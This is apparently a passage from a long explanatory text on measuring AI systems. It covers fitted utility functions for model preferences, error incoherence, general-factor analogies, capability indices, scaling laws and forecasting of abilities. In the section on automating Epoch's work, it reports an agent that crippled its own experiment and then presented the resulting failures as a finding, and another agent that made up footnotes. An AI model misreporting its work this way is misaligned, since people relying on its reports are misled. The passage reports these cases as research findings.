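and use the bell curve to convert $z$ into the probability that the model picks outcome 1. If outcome 1 has an average 1 higher than outcome 2 and each variance is 0.5, for example, then $z = 1$ and the model should pick outcome 1 about 84 percent of the time.

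This avoids the triviality objection. There are 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, and a model could in principle choose independently in each one. A utility function has to account for all of these choices with two numbers per outcome. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted function on held-out comparisons, and it predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

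They also looked for circular preferences, like the fruit trader's. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent did. But there are 20.7 million possible sets of three, so a rate just below 1 percent would still leave about 200,000 circles.

Other tests examined expected utility more directly. A coin flip between $100 and nothing should have a utility halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing, and more capable models came closer to this. They also came closer when they had to work out the probabilities themselves, for example by comparing "a Democrat wins the presidency" with victories by particular candidates. Another test used 20 small scenarios in which one starting situation might lead to a good outcome 70 percent of the time and another only 20 percent. In larger models, the value placed on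 a starting situation more closely matched the value of its likely outcomes. This effect disappeared when unrealistic probabilities replaced the realistic ones, which suggests that the models were using knowledge about causes and not just reacting to pleasant-sounding phrases.

Finally, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is far better than chance when there are many options, but the utilities don't explain many of the choices.

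These results fit Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction that large trained networks would come to weigh outcomes and probabilities, and he deserves some credit for it. But imitation could also explain them. Language models learn from text by people who have roughly consistent preferences and constantly write about them, so a better imitator of that text would give more consistent answers without wanting anything. The researchers found that the utilities of different models became more similar as the models grew, and suspected that overlapping training data was the reason. We would expect this from imitation, though it doesn't rule out that the models also act on what they learned.

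Critics argue that preferences like these are too unstable to count as values, because a model's answer can change with the wording of a question or the order of the options. The experiment averages over both orders, but a model that always answers "A" would then choose each outcome half the time and look the same as one that was truly indifferent. The forced choice also prevents a model from answering that it has no preference. The criticism about instability extends to the most striking result. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet the same model may deny such a preference if asked directly. However, larger models were more consistent across different versions of the same question, so the objection applies less strongly to them.

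Another doubt is that a model's preferences can be consistent at any one moment and still conflict over time, and steering towards a distant goal requires consistency over time. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different amount up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly. People tend to discount the future this way too. Suppose that a reward $n$ months away keeps $1/(1 + 0.1n)$ of its value. Then $1,000 now is worth more than $1,500 in a year (about $680), but $1,500 in six years (about $183) is worth more than $1,000 in five (about $143). An agent that applied this curve afresh as time passed would plan to wait for the $1,500, then choose the $1,000 once five years had passed. The researchers excluded from their main analysis any models whose answers didn't produce a consistent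 curve.

### Scattered errors in long tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what models do when they fail. If a capable AI does something its makers didn't intend, it might be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or it might be making a mess that serves no goal at all. The researchers separated these by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided its error into bias, which is how far its average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance, which is how much its behaviour differs from one attempt to the next:

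$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that picks the same wrong answer every time and close to 1 for a model whose errors are all inconsistent with one another.

The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and much weaker than today's best models. The tasks included answering science and general knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On one disconnection question, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time. Across all these tasks, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more of its error came from variance.

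Longer tasks are usually harder, which could have explained the pattern. So the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that were longer than the median with those that were shorter. Accuracy was similar, but errors in the longer attempts were considerably more scattered. This comparison is their strongest evidence because it holds both the task and the success rate roughly constant.

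The results on model size are less clear. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions errors became less consistent, though Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy. Some of it may come from the measure itself. In the software tasks, each attempt either passes or fails a given test. If a model passes a test in a share $p$ of its attempts, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, its variance is $p(1-p)$ and its total error is $1-p$. Its error-incoherence on that test is therefore

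$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

A model that never passes is 0 percent incoherent, one that passes half the time is 50 percent incoherent, and one that passes 90 percent of the time is 90 percent incoherent. So incoherence can rise on hard tasks simply because a model has started to succeed at them.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their results suggest this could change, since errors became less scattered when models had larger reasoning budgets or when the researchers combined several attempts. Developers can combine attempts at answering a question, but this is harder for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

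Their findings don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, whose utility function already allows for noise. A model can have a consistent aim and still miss it in a different way each time. Scattered errors also don't rule out a hidden aim, because the researchers measure bias against the answer they wanted. A model pursuing some other goal could give many different wrong answers, just as a burglar might try a different window every night to get into the same house.

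Neither experiment tested the most specific part of Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction, how a capable AI would divide limited resources between conflicting plans. Researchers could give an AI agent a fixed budget and several competing projects, work out beforehand how an expected utility maximiser would spend the money, and compare the agent's spending with that answer and with how people usually spend it. If the agent followed the theory where people usually violate it, as in Allais's choices, it would be hard to explain that as imitation.

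## Measuring intelligence without a theory of it

Psychologists have used intelligence tests to predict schoolchildren's marks for more than a century, and they still disagree about why the tests work. So a measure can be useful long before anyone can explain it. Several groups now hope to predict how machines will perform in a similar way, by combining many benchmark scores into one number. How far to trust that number on a new task depends partly on what produces it, which researchers haven't settled for people or machines.

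### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in different subjects. A correlation is 1 if two sets of results rise and fall exactly together, and 0 if there is no overall tendency for them to do so. Spearman found that children who did well in one subject tended to do well in all the others, including music. These are his correlations for four subjects at a preparatory school:

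| | French | English | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.51 |

He proposed that each result depends on one general factor, $g$, plus something specific to the subject. A subject's loading, $a$, is the correlation between results in that subject and $g$. If $g$ is the only thing connecting two subjects, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

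$$r_{ij} = a_i a_j$$

We can find the loadings by hand. Multiply the correlation of classics with French by that of classics with English, then divide by that of French with English. The French and English loadings cancel, leaving

$$a_{\text{classics}}^2 = \frac{0.83 \times 0.78}{0.67} \approx 0.966$$

so the loading for classics is 0.983. Dividing 0.83 and 0.78 by this gives 0.844 for French and 0.793 for English.

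This doesn't support Spearman's idea yet, because with three correlations and three unknowns you can nearly always find a solution. To test the idea, we can add music, whose correlation with classics gives it a loading of 0.63 / 0.983 = 0.641. The model then implies that music correlates 0.54 with French and 0.51 with English, and the measured correlations are 0.57 and 0.51. By Worrall's standard this match supports the idea, because the model had no unknowns left to adjust.

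With more tests, a computer finds the loadings that best fit all the correlations at once. The fit is rarely this good, because similar tests, such as two vocabulary tests, correlate more than $g$ alone would imply. In modern sets of tests, $g$ usually accounts for a little under half of the variation in scores.

### Predicting school and job performance

In 2015 Bettina Roth and other psychologists combined the results of 240 samples, with more than 100,000 pupils in all, and estimated the correlation between intelligence and school grades at 0.54. If the scores follow bell curves, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen pupils has the better grades about 68 percent of the time.

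Job performance is harder to predict from intelligence test scores. For years the standard estimate of the correlation was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. But employers can measure the performance only of people they hired, who tend to have similar test scores, and this lowers the correlation. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had adjusted it far too much, and estimated it at 0.31. In 2024 Sackett and another group looked only at studies from this century and got about 0.22. With a correlation of 0.22, the higher scorer of two random applicants would be the better worker only about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

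The tests can also fail completely as a guide to a different population. In many countries, average scores rose by roughly three points a decade during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Taken at face value, this means that an average adult of a century ago would score about 70 today, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability, yet those adults ran farms, businesses and governments. The gains were also much larger on abstract puzzles than on arithmetic or vocabulary, so the cause of the change between generations isn't simply what makes one classmate do better than another.

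### Why the correlations exist

Spearman suspected that $g$ was a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed that his correlations could arise without anything of the sort. Suppose the mind has 1,000 tiny abilities, all unrelated to each other, and each subject draws on a random selection of them. If English uses 630 and music uses 410, they will have about 258 in common by chance. The correlation between the two subjects is then

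$$\frac{258}{\sqrt{630 \times 410}} \approx 0.51$$

which is the figure in Spearman's table. In general, a subject that uses a share $p$ of the abilities behaves exactly as if it had a loading of $\sqrt{p}$ on a general factor, even though Thomson's model doesn't contain one.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, borrowing their equations from ecology. They suggested that abilities help each other grow, as when a child who reads well picks up more from a mathematics textbook. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the levels that two abilities would reach alone, and suppose each ability also gains a fifth of the other's level. They settle at

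$$x_1 = K_1 + 0.2x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + 0.2x_1$$

If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are unrelated and have equal variance, the finished abilities still have a correlation of $2(0.2)/(1 + 0.2^2) \approx 0.38$. With many abilities that all help each other, every correlation is positive and a general factor fits well.

You can predict marks from test scores without knowing which mechanism is right, but the answer matters a great deal if you want to improve people's abilities. If abilities reinforce each other, teaching a child to read better should eventually improve other abilities too. If they only share a cause, it might not. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported that young people with larger vocabularies went on to gain more in reasoning, and that those who reasoned better went on to gain more in vocabulary, as van der Maas's model implies. This is suggestive, but the three mechanisms could all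 be partly right.

### One factor across AI models

AI models' benchmark scores are correlated too. In 2023 David Ilić analysed 1,232 language models from a public leaderboard and found that one factor accounted for 85 percent of the variation in their scores, nearly twice the usual share in people. But many models on such leaderboards are slightly altered versions of the same few originals, so they are not independent cases. Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models that year and preferred three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

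Any such factor could also come from a third variable that affects every score. Among children aged 5 to 15, for example, shoe size is correlated with vocabulary because both increase with age. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with age, and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Among ten-year-olds, it would be about zero. AI models differ in size and training data far more than children differ in age, and a developer who spends more on both usually gets a model that is better at nearly everything. The shared factor may mostly reflect this spending. You could still use it to guess how a model will do on a new benchmark, but you couldn't infer that each model contains a single general ability, or that training a model on chess would make it better at law.

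The research group Epoch AI builds a well-known scale from these correlations. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one measure for comparing models over time. At its core is a formula of a kind that psychologists use for exams:

$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer picks the values that best fit all the known scores. If $\alpha_b$ is 0.1, a model should score 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73 percent when its capability is 10 points higher, and 88 percent when it is 20 points higher. Models needn't all be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap to link them.

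The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, a record, but that score doesn't make it 16 percent more capable than a model that scored 150. Small gaps between scores may not reflect a real difference in capability. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, but their 90 percent ranges overlap.

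In November Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it using the scores. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The new method still requires an arbitrary choice. Under the formula above, no finite capability produces a score of 100 percent, so Epoch has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. Replacing it with 99 percent puts the AI model 4.6 units of $1/\alpha_b$ above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9 percent puts it 6.9 units above. Within two weeks of the change, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index.

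### Two tied models at real work

Epoch AI has also compared its index with tasks closer to a real job. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do three pieces of his own work. He explained in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that benchmark designers favour neat, self-contained tasks because a computer must be able to grade them quickly, so benchmarks may miss abilities that are harder to test. All three attempts failed. One agent copied an article into a newsletter but made up the footnotes.

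By October there were 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each piece of work against the requirements an employee would have to meet, so 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent. Astra was slightly ahead on the index, so the two measures roughly agreed at that point.

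A score of 65 percent doesn't mean that a model is 65 percent of the way to doing the job, because it may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. In one experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employee who handed that in would have to redo the work, however well they had met the other requirements.

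In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models' successors and found that the measures no longer agreed. Fable 5.2 and Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but on Epoch's own tasks Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable averaged 17 points more. None of the six models in the test met the standard for employees.

With so few tasks, some of the 17-point gap between the two models could be luck. Suppose there were again 11 tasks, and the gap had a standard deviation of 25 points across them. The average gap would then have a standard error of $25/\sqrt{11} \approx 7.5$ points. The gap would probably be real, but its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32 points.

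Other tests of work don't support the conclusion that Fable is simply better at work in a way the index failed to measure. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though it found Astra poor at software engineering. OpenAI reported that Astra passed legal assignments at more than twice Fable's rate, according to IBTimes UK. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. If that's right, Astra should do well on assignments with a detailed brief, like the legal ones, and badly on Epoch's more open-ended ones.

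The problem that misleads employers also helps to explain how an index can be accurate in general and still miss a gap like this. Suppose that across all models the index has a correlation of 0.9 with scores on some new test. Now look only at the leading models, and suppose their index scores are a fifth as spread out. If everything else stays the same, the correlation among them falls to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2 + (0.9 \times 0.2)^2}} \approx 0.38$$

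If two models were picked from the whole field, the one with the higher index score would do better on the new test about 86 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent if both were leading models. Customers usually choose among the leading models, where the index is least useful.

### Rating the tasks

One response is to keep several scores for each model and work out which of them a given task depends on. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that a factor extracted from benchmark scores depends heavily on which models and benchmarks were analysed. They rated the tasks instead, aiming for a measure of each question's difficulty that doesn't depend on which models are tested.

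They wrote 18 sets of instructions for rating what a question demands, each on a scale from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

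The remaining two scales measure things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. The other is volume. If a model gets a simple sum right 95 percent of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60 percent of the time, though none of the sums is harder. The researchers separately recorded how easy the answer was to guess, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

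A language model then applied the instructions to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked its ratings against those of people. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they looked at how its success rate fell as the demand on that scale rose. A model's abilities on all the scales make up its profile. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. From the profile, you'd expect the model to fail, because the question demands a 4 on the second scale, where the model has a 2. If you knew only the averages, you'd expect it to succeed, because its average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

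Finally, they trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether a model would get a particular question right. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported about 88 percent accuracy for two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That number is hard to judge alone, because if a model gets 80 percent of questions right, always predicting a right answer is 80 percent accurate. A more informative result is that the program did better than predictors that worked directly from the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks that weren't in its training data. Predictions based on a question's demands therefore seem to carry over to new questions better than those based on its wording.

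The profiles also provide evidence about what causes different abilities to improve. In the 15 models tested, knowledge depended mostly on size. Models trained to reason at length before answering gained mainly in logic, mathematics and abstraction, and, more surprisingly, in understanding other minds. So at least two ways of improving models, making them larger and training them to reason, affect different abilities, and a single index combines their effects.

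*Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses the ratings to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for a full benchmark. None of this requires a theory of intelligence, but someone had to choose the 18 demands to rate, and the method will miss any ability they left out. Rating Epoch's work tasks in the same way would test whether Fable's advantage came from the tasks' demands. If it did, the two models' profiles should predict which tasks Fable does better on.

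### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is a mistake to place intelligence on a single scale. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, and argue that there is no principled way to decide how much each goal and environment should count. If you listed every type of task, gave each one a weight, and calculated that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, someone else could choose equally sensible weights and get a very different number.

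Which model ranks higher can depend on how the tests are weighted. In Journal du Net's comparison, GPT-6 Astra did better than Fable 5.1 on scientific computing but worse on Humanity's Last Exam. Astra has the higher average, 60.9 percent to 58.8, if the two tests count equally, but Fable leads 60.9 to 59.7 if the exam counts double.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that using people as the standard doesn't solve this, since it favours whatever our species is good at. A standard based on dolphins would be just as fair, and humans would score lower on it because we can't echolocate. They add that people who describe intelligence as growing exponentially are assuming a single scale, because exponential growth has to be growth in one quantity.

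An AI model's abilities can be uneven even within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeed without help at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involve launching them, and 25 percent of those that involve writing code to run finished models. A model's performance also depends on the software it runs in. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of everyday tasks when both ran in a program called Pi, but lost to it when both ran in Claude Code.

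Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no set of weights is the correct one, but the choice of weights often doesn't change the ranking. A model that beats another on nearly every task will score higher under almost any plausible weights. GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, and no reasonable scale would put it above Fable 5.2. A rough scale is reliable for comparisons like this. It can also be a fair guide to usefulness. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of office work. They expected higher scores to indicate more practical value, but not that whole professions could be automated, because the benchmark tasks are too self-contained.

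The AI entrepreneur Gabriel Alfour made a different objection in 2023, arguing that there is no IQ for AI and that people who would never claim there is one still reason as though there were. An IQ score is informative because someone who does well on a few mental tests will probably do well on others. In his view, nobody could make that kind of prediction about machines, whose abilities had arrived in what seemed like the wrong order. Computers mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation, and the models of 2023 wrote rhyming poetry but couldn't count the letter "i" in "inconspicuous".

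Several people replied that Alfour was conflating two claims. Abilities can be strongly correlated among existing models even if nobody can predict which new ability will appear next. The correlations exist, as Ilić's results suggest, so Alfour went too far in denying that machines have anything like a general factor. He was right that nobody can predict the order in which new abilities will appear, and no index shows that order.

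Alfour cared about this because of its implications for safety. He thought many people were counting on a warning, when AI would be visibly too intelligent for comfort but not yet able to do irreversible harm. One critic pointed out that a strong general factor would make such a warning less likely. If the abilities needed for a catastrophe are closely correlated, they may all arrive at about the same time, leaving people less chance of seeing one of them alone first. Another critic suggested building a good test for each important ability, such as coding, persuasion, work on biological weapons and getting round safety measures. That seems the better approach, since a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, which an index score of 174 doesn't show.

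## Scaling laws and the gap between training loss and ability

Developers can forecast a language model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, quite accurately before they train it. They use an empirical law that takes the size of the model and the amount of training text as inputs, so they don't need a definition of intelligence. Abilities such as repairing software or helping someone make a weapon have proved much harder to forecast, though most people care more about them than about the loss.

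### The Hoffmann formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted this formula to their losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model trains on. $E$ is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. The exponents determine how fast these two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

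With the published constants, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

If you double both the parameters and the text, the loss falls from 1.94 to 1.69 + 0.066 + 0.134 = 1.89. This takes about four times the compute, because training compute is roughly $6ND$. At a loss of 1.94, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 percent. At 1.89 it's about 15 percent, and even a perfect predictor would reach only about 18 percent.

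The model in this example is Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test the approach. An earlier law, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), had encouraged developers to spend extra compute mostly on bigger models. DeepMind's Gopher, for instance, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text, for which Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.99. They predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text, would do better for the same compute. Chinchilla fit that description, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

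### Refitting the curve

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the constants by reconstructing 240 of the data points from the coloured dots in a published graph. Their own fit was

$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

For Chinchilla this gives 1.97, close to the original 1.94. The two versions differ more for larger models. With ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its text, the original constants give a loss of 1.81, which is lower than a perfect predictor could get under the new ones. The two sets also imply different ways to divide a training budget between parameters and text. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, and the new ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla had.

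The original fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit, and Hoffmann and colleagues rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print. The rounding alone inflates the third term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues also reported very narrow margins of error. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that margins that narrow would require over 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably did fewer than 500.

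Researchers can correct mistakes like these, but some ambiguity remains even when the fitting goes well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for curves that fitted each set at least as well as the curve from the standard method. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Part of this spread came from the standard method missing the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

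### Forecasting a loss in advance

Despite this, developers have made some impressive predictions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting the curve $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $C$ is compute, to the final losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began, without using any results from that run, and the forecast was very close.

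A more recent example is Delphi, a family of openly published models that all follow one training recipe. According to marin-community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of these models, the team preregistered a forecast of its largest model's final loss, using runs with a three-hundredth of the compute. The forecast was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss.

The accuracy of a forecast depends heavily on the method. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on Delphi's seven largest runs. The team's own forecasts missed by 0.018 on average, while a plain Hoffmann fit to the smaller runs missed by 0.149, about three times the improvement Chinchilla would get from four times the compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula has a similar weakness on Hoffmann and colleagues' own data. The formula fits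 the full set of runs well, but its forecasts get worse as the compute gap between the fitted runs and the forecast runs widens.

Forecasters also need well-tuned small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, trying different settings such as the step size. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't see a scaling law. With 256, they found one accurate enough to forecast the loss of a model with 268 million parameters.

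In 2026 the Hoffmann formula is still probably the most popular form, as Mlodozeniec and Frei note, but developers fit new constants for their own recipes and often ignore the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed amount of training compute. The rule leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 4.9 trillion tokens takes as much compute to train as Chinchilla. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, its loss is slightly higher, 1.99 instead of 1.97. But it takes less than a third of the compute to run, so a company with millions of users would probably prefer it.

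### Why the loss doesn't reveal which tasks a model can do

The loss is an average over many kinds of text, so an important ability can have almost no effect on it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a difficult sum, and the probability a model gives these tokens rises from 1 percent to 99 percent. Its loss on them falls from 4.6 to 0.01, but its overall loss falls by only about 0.0005. Doubling Chinchilla's parameters and training text lowers the overall loss by a hundred times as much.

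Averages can also hide differences between types of text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) uses 255 models trained for the study to track the gaps between groups of text, such as regional varieties of English. Such gaps can widen or narrow while the average improves smoothly.

Training loss predicts ability better when developers keep the training data the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and architecture. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that, for each task, the scores of models with 14 million to 600 million parameters fell on a single curve when plotted against loss.

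The match between loss and ability isn't perfect. *ArchSpace* (2026) compares training recipes for models with a billion parameters. Every run finished within 1 percent of the lowest loss, but the run with the lowest loss didn't have the highest task score. A more serious limitation is that researchers can only measure the curve on models that already exist. If nobody has trained a model to a loss of 1.5 on a given body of text, we don't know what a model with that loss can do.

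### Sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities, which small models lack and which appear in larger ones with no sign of improvement beforehand. The next year Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from how people score the tests.

Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and a single mistake makes it wrong. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

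| Each digit right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

The model gets steadily better at predicting each digit, but if only fully correct answers count, its score stays near zero and then rises rapidly. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic tests with partial credit, the jumps mostly disappeared. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed for one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

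This convincingly explains the shape of the curve, but the jump still matters, because a phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a program that doesn't run. To predict the jump, you also have to know beforehand which partial score to track. Lourie and colleagues note that choosing the scoring rule carefully removes some, but not all, of the irregularity in task scores.

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which Schaeffer and another group of researchers described in 2024. The score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A small model might answer correctly by giving the right option a probability of 2 percent and each of three wrong options 1 percent, with the rest going to text that isn't one of the options. A larger model might give the right option 10 percent but one of the wrong options 15 percent. Its error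 on the right answer would be lower, at 2.3 instead of 3.9, but it would get the question wrong. To forecast the score, you would also have to forecast the probability the model will give each wrong option.

### Forecasting test scores

In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and others examined how often task scores follow a simple trend as models improve. In a later summary, they wrote that as few as 39 percent of tasks did so reliably. Scores on other tasks jump, fall as models get larger, or fall and then recover. In one test, models had to judge whether someone had been right to take a bet, given the odds and the result. Larger models did worse, apparently because they judged by the result. Extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 got almost every question right.

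One response is to replace simple formulas with a neural network. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one that forecasts a model's accuracy from its past scores and the detailed pattern of its losses. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for ordinary S-shaped curves. However, people don't understand how the forecasting network works, just as they don't understand the model it forecasts.

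For hard tests, the usual obstacle is that small models score close to zero, so there is no trend to extend. To get round this, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave the models help. In one version, the model sees a worked solution with some of the words hidden. In another, it sees only the beginning of the solution, and in a third, a stronger model influences its choice of each token. The researchers then fitted a single formula to all the scores:

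$$\text{accuracy} = \ell + \frac{a - \ell}{1 + e^{-(uC + vH + w)}}$$

$C$ is the logarithm of the training compute (or of the model's size), $H$ is the amount of help, $\ell$ and $a$ are the lowest and highest levels of the curve, and $u$, $v$ and $w$ set its steepness and position. The full version also has a minimum score for models too weak to show any progress. Because $C$ and $H$ appear in one sum, extra help has the same effect as a certain amount of extra compute. You set $H$ to zero to forecast how a larger model will do without help.

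On a set of school maths problems, the Delphi models scored close to zero without help until they reached $10^{22}$ operations of training compute. With half the words of the solution visible, models with about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7 percent. Using only models with up to $10^{20}$ operations, the researchers forecast the score of a model with a thousand times more compute to within 3 points of its actual 25.9 percent. An ordinary curve's forecast was 13 points too low. Across all their tests and model families, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves. In the worst case, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100 percent for a model that scored 12.

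These results suggest that test scores are more orderly than they look, but the forecasts weren't strictly advance predictions because the large models already existed. The best results also depended on several training runs at most levels of compute. With one run at each level, the average error on the Delphi models rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The hints also have to come from correct solutions or a stronger model, which rules out the forecasts people would most like to have, those about tasks that nobody can yet do.

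### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The Hoffmann formula describes only pre-training. Developers now put much of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. They also let the finished model reason at length before it replies. Neither step changes $N$ or $D$, but both can greatly raise a model's scores. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to one of its models in early 2025, the model's score on a mathematics competition for school pupils rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent with no further pre-training. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 86.7 percent.

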